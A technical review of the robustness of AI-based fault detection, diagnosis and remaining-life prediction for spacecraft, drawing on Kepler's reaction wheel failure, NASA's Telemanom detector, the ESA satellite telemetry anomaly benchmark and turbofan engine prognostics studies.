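# Robustness of AI-based prognostics and health management for spacecraft and other unattended systems

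## What health management does and what robustness means for it

Prognostics and health management (PHM) uses a machine's own sensor data to detect and diagnose faults, predict failure and choose a response. Khan and Yairi point out in *Trustworthy Autonomy through Ethics-Aware Integrity Monitoring* that aviation has long relied on PHM to cut maintenance costs and keep aircraft available. On a spacecraft, the data arrive as telemetry, meaning the measurements, status flags and counters that the craft records and sends to the ground. Each series in the telemetry, such as one temperature or voltage, is called a channel.

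Engineers once wrote the software that reads these channels as rules or equations, but they increasingly train it on past data. Trained software can fail when new data no longer resemble the training data. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when data, sensors or operating conditions differ from those in training. It matters most when nobody can inspect the machine in person, as with spacecraft and sometimes underwater vehicles, offshore turbines or remote power plants.

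### One fault from first sign to response

A reaction wheel is a flywheel that an electric motor spins inside a spacecraft. When the motor speeds the wheel up in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other, so it can point a telescope precisely without using propellant. Controlling all three axes takes at least three wheels, and designers commonly fit four. The wheels turn almost without pause for years, and their bearings wear. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello et al., 2025) lists three missions that wheel failures compromised, including NASA's planet-hunting Kepler telescope. Kepler launched in March 2009 with four wheels and lost wheel 2 in July 2012. The history of wheel 4 after that covers every stage of health management.

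Detection turns raw telemetry into an alarm, or a score that rises as the data look less normal. A wheel has no friction sensor, so software has to infer friction from the spin rate ω and the motor current I. The wheel's equation of motion is J·dω/dt = K·I + f, where J is its inertia, K·I is the motor torque and f is the friction torque, so f = J·dω/dt − K·I. If the motor needs more torque than usual to produce the same change in speed, friction has gone up. Kepler's controllers saw this in January 2013, when wheel 4 needed an unusually high torque to turn, as SpaceNews reported at the time.

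Diagnosis uses an alarm and the telemetry around it to name a fault, sometimes with a probability. The algorithm of Penacho Riveiros and colleagues does this for a window of a few hours, or about 80,000 measurements. It first looks for moments when friction jumps. It then fits two coefficients between the jumps, one for dry friction (solid surfaces touching) and one for viscous friction (drag from the lubricant, which grows with speed). Next, it assigns each jump to the mechanism that most likely caused it, such as a pocket of oil or a shift in the bearing. Finally, a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between labelled examples, marks each possible anomaly as present or absent.

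The algorithm reached about 95% accuracy with fewer than 3% false positives on data from a simulator built by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. Most of those data were nominal, so the algorithm could be less accurate on anomalies than it was overall. On Kepler, people diagnosed the problem. They ruled out solar flares as the cause of the torque spikes and suspected wear inside the wheel, according to Spaceflight Now.

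Prognosis uses the diagnosed fault, its history and the component's planned use to estimate remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of operating cycles left before the component no longer does its job. Because future loads are not known exactly, the estimate is naturally expressed as a probability distribution. *Rethinking System Health Management* (2019) describes it as the probability of each possible end-of-life date within some horizon, given the diagnosed fault. RUL is then the end-of-life date minus the present date.

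The Kepler team had one earlier failure, that of wheel 2, to compare with wheel 4. In early April 2013, deputy project manager Charlie Sobeck told SpaceNews that the two wheels behaved very differently. Friction in wheel 2 had become erratic about six months before it failed, while friction in wheel 4 had jumped between a low and a high level ever since launch. By the end of April, he was telling SpaceNews that wheel 4 was "very reminiscent" of wheel 2. Wheel 2 had run with high friction for slightly more than six months before it failed, and wheel 4 had done so for almost four. Taken literally, the comparison implied that wheel 4 had roughly two months left, although the team published no such figure. Cowing (2013), in *Kepler Mission Manager Update*, dates the wheel's apparent failure to 11 May, less than two weeks after Sobeck's second comment.

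Response combines the health estimate with the mission's goals to choose an action, which may be a command, a restriction on use or a decision to do nothing. NASA rested Kepler's wheels for ten days, hoping that the lubricant would spread out again, but the rest had no effect. Operators also ran the wheels faster and warmer to help the lubricant work, and began planning for a mission on two wheels. Engineers on Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter, had more success in a similar position. After one of its wheels developed an unstable bearing cage, they limited wheel use and chose wheel speeds with a dedicated software tool (NASA, *Manage Reaction Wheels as a Limited Spacecraft Resource*, 2005). Lee and Wang (2013), in *Inflight Performance of Cassini Reaction Wheel Bearing Drag in 1997-2013*, credit the tool with significantly reducing the time the wheels spent at harmful low speeds.

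*Rethinking System Health Management* disputes this chain of stages, arguing that a separate prognosis is not meaningful for a system under active control. Kepler shows why someone might think so. The life of its wheel 4 depended on how fast and how warm the operators chose to run it, so any forecast of that life had to assume the decision it was meant to inform. Some designs partly drop the separation. *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (2025) proposes a controller that estimates a wheel's degradation and compensates for it in the same step. The four stages are still useful for locating an error, because an error in any one of them affects everything that follows.

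### Alarm limits, physics and learned models

The simplest detector is a fixed alarm limit, which raises an alarm when a channel leaves a band that an engineer has set. Limits take little computation and anyone can check them, but they test each value without its context. They suit wheel 4 poorly because its friction had two usual levels. A limit between those levels would have raised alarms from launch onwards, through four years in which the wheel worked, and a limit above the higher level would have raised none while friction stayed within its old range.

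A physics-based model compares telemetry with the predictions of equations that describe the machine. Its parameters have physical meaning, so an engineer can see why it raised an alarm. Its weakness is that the equations leave things out. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues measured the error from one such omission. When they fitted each simulated run with a single constant dry-friction coefficient, the average error beyond sensor noise was 0.13, on a scale where the lowest friction was about 1. When they allowed the coefficient to jump, the error fell to about 0.0025, but someone had to know about the jumps to include them. Even a well-understood reaction wheel behaves differently at low speed. *Determining Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Friction Parameters* explains that below about 250 revolutions per minute, the bearings in Cassini's wheels lose the lubricant film that separates their surfaces.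 A friction law fitted at high speed will not describe the bearings in that state.

Learned models infer the relation between telemetry and health from examples. They are attractive for satellites because a whole satellite has thousands of interacting parts and no complete set of equations, but plenty of telemetry. They can detect combinations of small changes across channels that no written rule covers, and they don't always need examples of faults. *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning in Prognostics* (2020) describes a network trained only on data from healthy operation to output a single constant. When conditions differ from those of training, the output moves away from the constant, and the software treats the deviation as a sign of a fault. However, a healthy machine in an unfamiliar condition can produce the same deviation. Khan and Yairi list this difficulty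 outside the training conditions as a main weakness of data-driven methods, along with the need for large amounts of labelled data. They regard hybrids of physics and learning, such as the friction algorithm above, as a practical compromise.

### What being unattended changes

An unattended system is one that people cannot inspect, repair or command in the time a fault takes to develop. Whether a system is unattended therefore depends on the fault as much as on the machine. Friction in Kepler's wheel 4 rose over four months, which gave operators time to consult, rest the wheel and change its speed. They had no time to respond to the final loss of pointing. Spaceflight Now reported that the onboard computer detected the drift on a Sunday and put the craft in safe mode, a minimal state in which it waits for instructions. Engineers found out two days later because the ground was in contact with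 Kepler only twice a week.

Distant spacecraft face signal delays as well as such gaps. A radio signal from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth, and a reply takes just as long. Adachi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Data‒Driven Fault Diagnosis of Numerical Spacecraft Propulsion Systems*, say that deep-space missions need new ways of diagnosing propulsion faults because of communication delay.

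The lack of inspection and repair also leaves the models with less training data. When a bearing fails in a workshop, a mechanic can open it and record the fault, which becomes a label for training the next model, but nobody can do this in orbit. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues write that the nature of wheel failures remains unknown and that the few sensors on a wheel cannot fully show its condition. Failures are also rare, so run-to-failure data, which follow a unit from healthy operation until it breaks, are scarce. Hamato, Yamamoto and colleagues, in *Assessment of simulation-based data augmentation technique by Uncertainty Quantification*, respond to the shortage at the Japanese space agency JAXA by generating training data for a propulsion system from a physics model. They also estimate the uncertainty in the physics model's inputs and form, which is sensible because a network trained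 on simulated faults learns the simulator's errors too.

Computing power is also limited, and safeguards use some of it. The friction algorithm runs in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to use on board. It can ignore a jump that fits no mechanism well, which helps it cope with false jumps. But each use of this option multiplies the number of explanations it must compare, and in bad cases the work grows exponentially with the number of jumps.

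How much harm an error does depends on who acts on the output. Much health software only advises people on the ground. *Reaction Wheel Friction Telemetry Data Processing Methodology and On-Orbit Experience* (Hacker, Ying and Lai, 2015) describes a ground tool that the operator Globalstar built after a wheel failed on one of its satellites. The tool tracks bearing friction and gives early warning. A false alarm from such a tool takes up some hours of an engineer's time. On Cassini, flight software estimated the drag on each wheel, and people on the ground followed the trend and decided what to do.

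Software that acts on board has no such filter. When Kepler lost its pointing, the onboard software also switched off redundant electronics that might have caused the problem. Engineers on the ground later ruled those units out as the cause and, as Cowing reports, switched them back on. Switching them off was cautious and reversible, and it followed a fixed procedure. A learned model allowed to switch off equipment would need to meet a much higher standard than one that sends a message to an engineer.

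### Robustness and the ways data can shift

Researchers agree that robustness matters but use the word to mean different things. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou list it as one of four essential characteristics of a data-driven prognostic model, along with uncertainty, interpretability and feasibility. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review, found studies that tested robustness as tolerance of noisy data, as performance under changed conditions, as consistent error across battery types, and as the avoidance of false alarms. The false-alarm study used a single turbine with one documented fault. The review judged the evidence inconclusive, largely because results on such different questions cannot be combined. A claim of robustness therefore has to state which change the model withstood and by what measure.

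Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, can be stated more exactly. Let x be the input, for instance a window of wheel telemetry, and y the health state, such as "healthy" or "worn bearing". Training data come from a joint distribution that factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the probability of each telemetry pattern, and p(y) is the probability of each health state. A diagnostic model is trained to estimate p(y|x), the probability of a health state given the telemetry.

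On Kepler, p(x) changed when operators began running the wheels faster and warmer. Speeds and temperatures that had been rare became normal, although the bearings had not suddenly become more worn. If the same readings still imply the same wear, a model that had captured the true relation would still work. A model fitted mainly to the earlier conditions has to extrapolate and may wrongly flag the new conditions as a fault.

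A fleet's p(y) changes as it ages, since few wheels are degraded in the first year after launch and more are in the tenth. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of degraded wheels and raises a false alarm on 3% of healthy ones. If 20% of the wheels in the test data are degraded, 89% of alarms are correct. If only 1% are degraded, as might be true of a young fleet, the share falls to 24%, even though neither the detector nor the signature of a worn bearing has changed. The example also shows that different kinds of shift can occur together, because when p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays fixed, p(y|x) changes too, and usually p(x) with it.

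p(y|x) can also change when the physics changes, so that the same reading indicates a different condition. For example, viscous friction depends on the age of the lubricant. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues hold the viscous coefficient constant, which is reasonable for a window of a few hours, and detect a viscous anomaly by comparing the coefficient with a threshold learned from labelled data. Over several years, the coefficient of a healthy wheel may drift towards that threshold. A value that indicated a fault in the first year could be the result of ordinary ageing in the eighth, and the model could not distinguish the two unless its inputs included age. Shift that develops over time like this is called concept drift. A sensor error can look like any of these changes in the data while the wheel stays healthy.

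Khan, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2021) addressed the subject in *Robustness of AI-based prognostic and systems health management*, published in *Annual Reviews in Control*. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) distinguished the "known unknowns" of AI systems in general, which are errors in what a system models and about which it can reason explicitly, from the "unknown unknowns", which are phenomena that its models do not contain. This distinction also applies to health management.

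Model errors are easier to handle, because the designer can say in advance what may be wrong. One defence of this type is the option to ignore a doubtful jump in friction. Its designers knew that the detector would sometimes report jumps that had not happened, so they assigned that error a probability and included it in the calculation. They also set the detector to miss very few real jumps, since a later stage can discard a false jump but cannot recover a missed one.

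Engineers cannot prepare in this way for unknown phenomena. Lee and Wang describe how Cassini's bearing cages started and stopped vibrating spontaneously and unpredictably. A classifier with a fixed list of anomalies has no output for a fault that is not on the list, so it must report one of the listed faults or none. Adding more faults to the list helps only up to a point. Dietterich argues that nobody can enumerate everything that might affect a system, and that a model which tried would need an enormous amount of training data, because error grows with a model's complexity and shrinks with the number of examples. There are too few examples of spacecraft faults to train such a model.

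Some errors of both kinds appear only in use, so operators also need to check the software against what actually happens, and in orbit they often have incomplete information about that. In July 2013 engineers commanded both of Kepler's failed wheels to spin. Wheel 4 turned in only one direction and wheel 2 in both, each with much more friction than a good wheel, according to Scientific American's *Full Recovery Unlikely for NASA's Planet-Hunting Kepler Spacecraft*. Such a test can show whether an alarm about a degraded wheel was right, but it cannot show which part of the bearing failed, which operators would need to know to check the diagnosis.

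## Detecting anomalies in spacecraft telemetry

Most spacecraft still rely on fixed alarm limits to detect anomalies, although engineers have tried more elaborate tools. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou et al., 2018) describes two that NASA used on the Space Shuttle mission STS-115. Both compared new data with similar past data. They found every anomaly that the mission's engineers had identified, but also flagged many events that were not anomalies.

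Limits catch point anomalies, which are single values far outside the usual range. They miss contextual anomalies, where a usually normal value is wrong for the moment, such as when a panel stays warm after the spacecraft enters Earth's shadow. They also miss collective anomalies, where each value is acceptable but the sequence is abnormal. Engineers use learned detectors mainly to catch these two types.

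### How a forecasting detector works

Hundman and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built Telemanom, a detector that compares each telemetry channel with a forecast of its values. They developed it on data from the Earth-observing satellite SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity, and new detectors are now usually compared with it.

The forecast comes from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Each channel has its own network, which lets an engineer trace an alarm to that channel. The network is trained on normal data and predicts the channel's next value from its previous values and the commands sent to the spacecraft. The commands help because a rise in temperature is normal after a command to switch on a heater but may not be without one.

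Telemanom then computes the error as the absolute difference between the actual and predicted values, e = |y − ŷ|. Even a good network forecasts abrupt changes poorly, so a normal switch between two states produces a spike in the error. Telemanom dampens these spikes by replacing each error with a weighted average of recent errors.

The next step is to set a threshold for the smoothed errors. Telemanom tries several candidates of the form ε = μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors and z usually lies between 2 and 10. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of

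(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + m²)

Here n is the number of errors above the threshold, m is the number of continuous runs they form, and Δμ and Δσ are how much the mean and standard deviation fall when those errors are removed. A good threshold therefore separates a few extreme errors, close together in time, from the rest.

Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 smoothed errors, 993 equal 1, four isolated ones equal 5, and three in a row equal 10. The mean is 1.043 and the standard deviation is 0.552. With z = 7, the threshold is 4.9, and all seven large errors lie above it in five separate runs. Without them, the remaining errors are all equal, but the denominator is 7 + 5² = 32, so the score is only 0.03. With z = 8, the threshold is 5.5, and only the three consecutive errors lie above it. The denominator is 3 + 1² = 4 and the score is 0.14, so Telemanom picks the higher threshold and treats the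 four isolated errors as normal.

The last step, pruning, removes weak alarms. Telemanom sorts the runs by peak error and checks whether the drop from each peak to the next exceeds a minimum percentage. In an example from Hundman and colleagues, the minimum is 10%, two runs peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest error outside those runs is 0.00994. The drop from the first peak to the second is 23%, so the first run stays an anomaly. The drop from the second peak to the highest remaining error is only 7%, so Telemanom relabels the second run as normal.

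All of this is relative to the channel's own recent errors, so one method can serve thousands of channels, but a trivial deviation can stand out on a very quiet one. The published code limits this problem by never counting smoothed errors below 0.05 as anomalous. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, point out that this rule strongly affects the results and suits only some kinds of data, yet the original article hardly documents it.

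Slow faults are also difficult to detect. The default window in the version that Kotowski and colleagues tested is 250 samples, or about two hours at one sample every 30 seconds. Friction that rises over four months, as it did in Kepler's wheel 4, hardly changes in two hours. The forecast would probably follow the rise, so the error would stay small.

### Reconstruction and density methods

A reconstruction detector compresses a window of telemetry into a few numbers and rebuilds the window from them. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal windows well and unfamiliar ones badly. Kotowski and colleagues tested DC-VAE, a network of this type that also estimates a standard deviation for each rebuilt value. It raises an alarm when the real value differs from the rebuilt one by more than three standard deviations, or five in a stricter version. This rule is much simpler than Telemanom's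 threshold, but it does not join neighbouring detections into one alarm, so noise produces scattered false alarms.

Density methods flag values that were rare in the training data, without making a prediction. The simplest in the same tests, GlobalSTD, flags any value more than three or five standard deviations from the channel's mean. If a channel followed a normal distribution and produced a value every 30 seconds, a threshold of three standard deviations would cause about eight false alarms a day. A threshold of five would nearly eliminate them in theory, but real channels drift, switch between levels and contain outliers. GlobalSTD also cannot detect an anomaly within the usual range or a broken relation between two channels. An isolation forest handles several channels together. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that become separated from the rest after few splits.

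Every algorithm in the tests needs evenly spaced data, but satellites record different channels at different and changing rates, and contact problems leave gaps. Kotowski and colleagues filled the gaps by repeating the last known value until a new one arrived. This avoids inventing impossible values or using future data, but the algorithm can no longer distinguish new measurements from repeated ones. On three days in one mission's training data, a rapidly changing sampling rate left small gaps that many algorithms flagged, although the satellite was behaving normally.

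False alarms also increase with the number of channels. If each channel had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day and the channels were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day would be 6% with six channels and 44% with 58. Real channels are connected, which can cause more false alarms when a model takes many channels as input, because a disturbance in one can make the forecasts for others less accurate.

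### Rare nominal events

Operators expect or plan many of the unusual changes in telemetry, such as those caused by commanded manoeuvres, calibrations and eclipses. Kotowski and colleagues call these rare nominal events. A detector that has learned only common behaviour will usually flag them. A reset, for example, is a rare nominal event if someone commanded it and an anomaly otherwise. The telemetry may look almost identical in both cases, so a detector needs information about commands to distinguish them.

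Commands are hard to use for detecting anomalies. One of the two missions in the benchmark has 698 different commands, which the satellite executed about 1.6 million times, but only 11 of the commands received the highest rating for usefulness. The engineers would accept one alarm the first time a new type of rare nominal event occurs, but none after that. A detector would therefore have to learn from a single correction by an operator, which none of the algorithms that Kotowski and colleagues tested can do explicitly.

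### The European Space Agency benchmark

Earlier public datasets were too small and too easy to show how much these problems matter. Kotowski and colleagues built a larger one with spacecraft operations engineers, the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry (ESA-ADB). It holds about 1.55 billion data points from two missions. Engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled the events in each channel by hand, then used detection algorithms over several passes to find events they had missed. The benchmark excludes a third mission because its few anomalies were trivial to detect and much of its data was missing or invalid.

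The reported totals are 148 anomalies and 690 rare nominal events, although the counts for the separate missions add up to one more of each. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events, while Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. Detectors monitor either 58 channels on Mission 1 and 47 on Mission 2, or subsets of six and eleven channels, respectively. They train on the first half of each mission and are tested on the second.

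The channels were renamed, the values rescaled and the timeline stretched by an undisclosed factor to protect confidential information. The data therefore cannot be used to test whether detectors that use physical equations would do better, because nobody outside the project knows which channel records, say, a wheel speed.

### How the benchmark scores a detector

The main score counts events instead of samples. Each labelled event counts once, however long it lasts, and a detector finds it if any part of an alarm overlaps with it. Recall R is the share of events found. Precision P is the share of detections that match a real event. The two combine into the F0.5-score, which gives precision more weight:

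F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

Counting events this way gives perfect precision and recall to a detector that raises one continuous alarm, because the alarm overlaps with every event and produces no separate false detection. ESA-ADB corrects this by multiplying precision by the true negative rate, the share of normal time in which the detector raises no alarm. A continuous alarm has a true negative rate of zero, so its corrected precision is also zero.

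For example, a detector with a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.6 and a true negative rate of 0.8 has a corrected precision of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its score is 1.25 × 0.72 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.72 + 0.6) = 0.69, compared with 0.82 without the correction. The correction is large here because the detector is in alarm for a fifth of normal time.

Precision has more weight because false alarms take time to investigate and make operators stop using a system. Other scores measure whether the detector identifies the right subsystem and channels, whether it repeats alarms for one event, and when the alarm starts. The engineers ranked these aspects, and the benchmark compares two detectors on a lower-ranked aspect only if they tie on all higher ones.

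### How the standard detectors performed

Kotowski and colleagues adapted Telemanom to forecast all the channels with one network, because training one network per channel would have taken months. They also removed the fixed floor of 0.05. A second version, called pruned, has a floor of 0.007, which they chose by hand after looking at errors in the training data. This rule is cruder than the original pruning, which compares neighbouring peaks.

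The table gives the corrected F0.5-score of five detectors from the benchmark. The first number in each cell covers anomalies and rare nominal events together, as in the benchmark's main results. The second covers anomalies alone.

| Detector | Mission 1, 6 channels | Mission 1, 58 channels | Mission 2, 11 channels | Mission 2, 47 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom | 0.178 / 0.090 | 0.008 / 0.005 | 0.224 / 0.001 | 0.064 / 0.001 |
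| Telemanom, pruned | 0.786 / 0.968 | 0.061 / 0.039 | 0.842 / 0.000 | 0.071 / 0.001 |
| DC-VAE, 5 standard deviations | 0.075 / 0.026 | 0.007 / 0.004 | 0.079 / <0.001 | 0.011 / <0.001 |
| GlobalSTD, 5 standard deviations | 0.253 / 0.211 | 0.003 / 0.002 | 0.075 / <0.001 | 0.241 / 0.001 |
| Isolation forest on windows | <0.001 / <0.001 | out of memory | 0.949 / 0.000 | 0.042 / <0.001 |

On the six Mission 1 channels, the fixed floor raises Telemanom's score from 0.178 to 0.786. Precision rises from 0.148 to 0.999, while recall falls from 0.894 to 0.424. The test half contains 65 events on these channels, 29 of them anomalies. The pruned version misses about 30 more events than the original, nearly all of them rare nominal events that operators do not want flagged. Only two are anomalies, so recall for anomalies alone falls from 0.931 to 0.862.

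On these channels, rare nominal events apparently produced smaller forecast errors than anomalies did, so a well-chosen floor could separate them. Commands cannot explain the separation, because the models for the small subsets receive none. The separation is also unreliable. In Mission 2, the pruned version scores 0.842 on the small subset without finding any of the four anomalies in the test half. The isolation forest also finds none of them, yet it scores 0.949, the best result in the table for all events. Both scores come entirely from alarms on rare nominal events, most of which are sudden and large.

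Kotowski and colleagues counted rare nominal events as correct detections because no algorithm in the benchmark could tell them from anomalies. They acknowledge that the results for anomalies alone matter to operators. The main score can rank a detector that flags rare nominal events above one that ignores them, which is the opposite of what they ask of a detector, so the score for anomalies alone is the better starting point for comparing methods on ESA-ADB. The test half of Mission 2 has only nine anomalies, however, which is too few to rank detectors reliably by that score.

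Scores drop sharply when the detectors run on all channels. The best score on Mission 1 is 0.061, from pruned Telemanom, with a precision of 0.050 and a recall of 0.870. That precision could mean up to 19 false detections for each correct one, or fewer if the true negative rate accounts for part of the loss. The best score on Mission 2 is 0.241, from GlobalSTD, the simplest detector tested. It finds 97% of all events but only one in six anomalies.

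The full sets contain more events, so these scores cannot be compared directly with those for the subsets. Kotowski and colleagues therefore used only the small subsets to test the models trained on all channels. On Mission 1, pruned Telemanom's score on the same six channels dropped from 0.786 to 0.054. Its recall rose from 0.424 to 0.848, but its precision fell from 0.999 to 0.043. This would happen if the larger network generally made bigger forecast errors, so that many more errors exceeded the fixed floor. Kotowski and colleagues also found that false detections often spread into irrelevant channels because the channels are closely connected.

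Telemanom's timing was also poor. On the six Mission 1 channels, only 14% of its correct detections began after the event did. The engineers disliked alarms that came well before anything was visible, because they could not confirm them and would take them for false alarms. The paper attributes the problem to forecasting and smoothing.

Speed is less of an obstacle, at least for a limited number of channels. Telemanom processed the second half of Mission 1 in about two hours on an ordinary graphics card. Members of the same team had earlier shown that Telemanom could run in real time on board ESA's small experimental satellite OPS-SAT.

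### How much data a detector needs

A new satellite has no archive of telemetry to train on, so Kotowski and colleagues also trained the detectors on shorter histories. On the Mission 1 subset, pruned Telemanom scored 0.227 with 3 months of data, 0.311 with 10, 0.776 with 21 and 0.786 with 84. On Mission 2, the isolation forest's score rose from 0.020 with 1 month to 0.901 with 5, although, given the results above, the improvement may be only in detecting rare nominal events. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a detector needs at least 21 months of data on Mission 1 and 5 on Mission 2.

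More training data did not always help. The version of Telemanom without the floor scored 0.309 when trained on 42 months of Mission 1 data but only 0.178 when trained on 84. The authors suspect concept drift, though they did not test this. All the models were tested on the second half of the mission, so a model trained on the first three months of Mission 1 was tested on data recorded at least 81 months later. Its low score reflects both the small amount of training data and its age, and operators who retrained regularly would avoid much of the effect of age. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) proposes monthly retraining and adaptive thresholds for this purpose, and reports results on ESA data that match or exceed supervised baselines.

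### Claims of progress since the benchmark

Several teams have reported better results on ESA-ADB. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* chooses a detection method for each mission according to the statistics of its data, which suits missions that differ so much. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) combines many models that use statistical features and characteristic short patterns, and reports top-tier results in a public ESA competition. The method was designed specifically for Mission 1, so its value on another satellite is uncertain.

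In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, between three supervised networks, which learn from labelled anomalies, and two unsupervised methods. One of the networks, a multiscale convolutional network, detects patterns of different lengths. The other two, a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network, model the links between correlated channels. The unsupervised methods were Elliptic Envelope, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the normal data, and ECOD, which adds up how extreme a point is on each channel.

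They conclude that supervised networks perform better overall but need more computing time. The graph attention network reached an F0.5-score of 0.781 on all Mission 1 channels, but the published figures do not support comparing this with the best original baseline's score of 0.061.

Nguyen and colleagues define accuracy as TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of events found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of events missed. Recall is TP / (TP + FN) and precision is TP / (TP + FP). Accuracy can't exceed either of them, because each of their denominators omits one of the terms in accuracy's. Yet on the small Mission 1 subset, the graph attention network has an accuracy of 0.898 and a recall of 0.012. All twelve supervised results break at least one of these limits, while none of the unsupervised results do.

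The supervised figures do fit the ordinary meaning of accuracy, the share of all samples that the model labels correctly. If q is the share of samples that are anomalous, then

1 − accuracy = q · (1 − R + R · (1/P − 1))

The published figures for each of the three networks give q = 4.7% on the full Mission 1 data and q = 11.1% on the full Mission 2 data. If the results count samples, q should be the same for all models tested on the same data, and the match is hard to explain otherwise. The supervised rows therefore almost certainly count samples (or short windows), while the unsupervised rows appear to count events.

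This difference matters because counting samples gives more weight to long events. The test half of Mission 1 contains one rare nominal event of almost 11 days and another of 79 minutes, so the first counts about 200 times as much as the second, and a network can reach high recall by finding a few long events. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the true negative rate and resampled the data at different intervals, 30 seconds for the supervised networks and 10 for the unsupervised methods. Their study therefore does not establish that supervised networks beat unsupervised ones, or that either group beats the original baselines.

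The tables contain other errors. The graph convolutional network has identical results on the full Mission 1 data and the small Mission 2 subset in all five measures, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake. For ECOD on the Mission 2 subset, the stated precision and recall give an F0.5-score of about 0.48, but the table has 0.219. The Mission 1 table lists training times of 91 hours for the graph convolutional network and 7 for the multiscale network, while part of the text reverses them. Until the figures are corrected, engineers should not use them to choose a detector.

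### Language models as detectors

General-purpose language models could remove the need to train a detector for each satellite. A user gives the model a series of numbers as text and asks it either to identify anomalies or to predict the next values. In the second case, large prediction errors are treated as anomalies. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, tested both methods with open-source models on simulated data from star sensors and gyroscopes, which measure a spacecraft's orientation and rotation. They injected three types of fault: a frozen value, a constant offset and a growing deviation.

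The models did fairly well on single channels but remained behind the best unsupervised detectors. Prediction worked better than asking the models directly to find anomalies. When they monitored several channels at once, their alarms were close to random guessing in correctness and continuity. This is a serious weakness for spacecraft, where many faults appear only in the relation between channels. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped modestly, but retrieving relevant background knowledge made no significant difference.

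Half of the test data in this study was anomalous, compared with less than 2% in ESA-ADB. Because anomalies are so rare in real telemetry, the same rate of false alarms would give much lower precision. Liu and colleagues also tried the models on one real anomaly in orbit. The models detected it in time but also raised false alarms. Worked examples reduced the false alarms, while retrieved knowledge made them worse. Newer language models may do better, and the results do not apply to models pretrained on time series, for which Kotowski and colleagues suggest their dataset as a resource. The language models in this test were more convenient but less accurate than the detectors they would replace, and they had the same problem with false alarms.

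## Diagnosing faults and predicting remaining life under unfamiliar conditions

After a detector raises an alarm, diagnosis identifies the fault and prognosis estimates the machine's remaining life. Learned models do both by comparing the machine with earlier ones that failed, so they are least reliable when a machine fails in a new way. Because spacecraft failures are rare, much of the evidence comes from simulated jet engines.

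### Three ways to estimate remaining life

In *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) compared three models, each from a different family of data-driven methods, that estimate remaining useful life (RUL) from sensor histories.

The LSTM, the kind of network that Telemanom uses to forecast telemetry, learns to predict RUL directly from readings. It trains on short windows, here three consecutive readings, each labelled with the number of cycles the engine had left, and then predicts that number for new windows. The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate a range. They ran the network many times on the same window, switched off random neurons each time, and took the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. The width of the range depends partly on the share of neurons switched off, which the designer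 chooses.

The adaptive hidden semi-Markov model treats wear as a one-way progression through a series of damage states (seven in this study) that ends in failure. Nobody can observe the earlier states directly, so the model infers the current one from the readings. It also learns how long engines usually stay in each state. RUL is the time left in the current state plus the expected time in the later ones. The model is adaptive because it corrects these times for each engine. If an engine leaves a state early, the model shortens the expected time in the remaining states.

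The particle filter works with whole wear curves, which the researchers made by fitting a polynomial to each training engine's sensor history. After ten readings from a new engine, the filter selects the training engines with the most similar data and makes 150 slightly different versions of their curves, called particles. With each new reading, it gives more weight to the particles that match. It then follows the curves forward until their average reaches the failure threshold. Kepler's team reasoned similarly when they compared wheel 4 with wheel 2.

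### How to score a prediction

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square error (RMSE). For N predictions ŷ and true values y, it is

RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (ŷ − y)² )

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight because it squares them, so errors of 10 and 50 cycles have an RMSE of 36, although their average is 30. It also treats overestimates and underestimates of remaining life alike. On an unattended machine, an overestimate is usually worse because the component fails while the operators are still relying on it.

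Coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the prediction intervals, measures whether the model's stated uncertainty is accurate. If the interval at time t runs from l to u, the prediction scores 1 when the true value y satisfies l ≤ y ≤ u and 0 otherwise, and coverage is the average score over the engine's life. For 95% intervals, coverage should be about 95%. A model can reach high coverage by giving very wide intervals, so coverage means little without a measure of width.

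### The Delft experiment

The comparison, led by researchers at Delft University of Technology, used data from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulator of turbofan engines that has become a standard benchmark. The benchmark has four datasets, each with records of at least 100 engines run until failure. Salinas-Camus and colleagues warn that real operators rarely have so many failures to learn from and that the simulator simplifies the engine. Most studies also use only the first dataset, FD001, which has one type of fault and one operating condition, so good results on it are little evidence of robustness.

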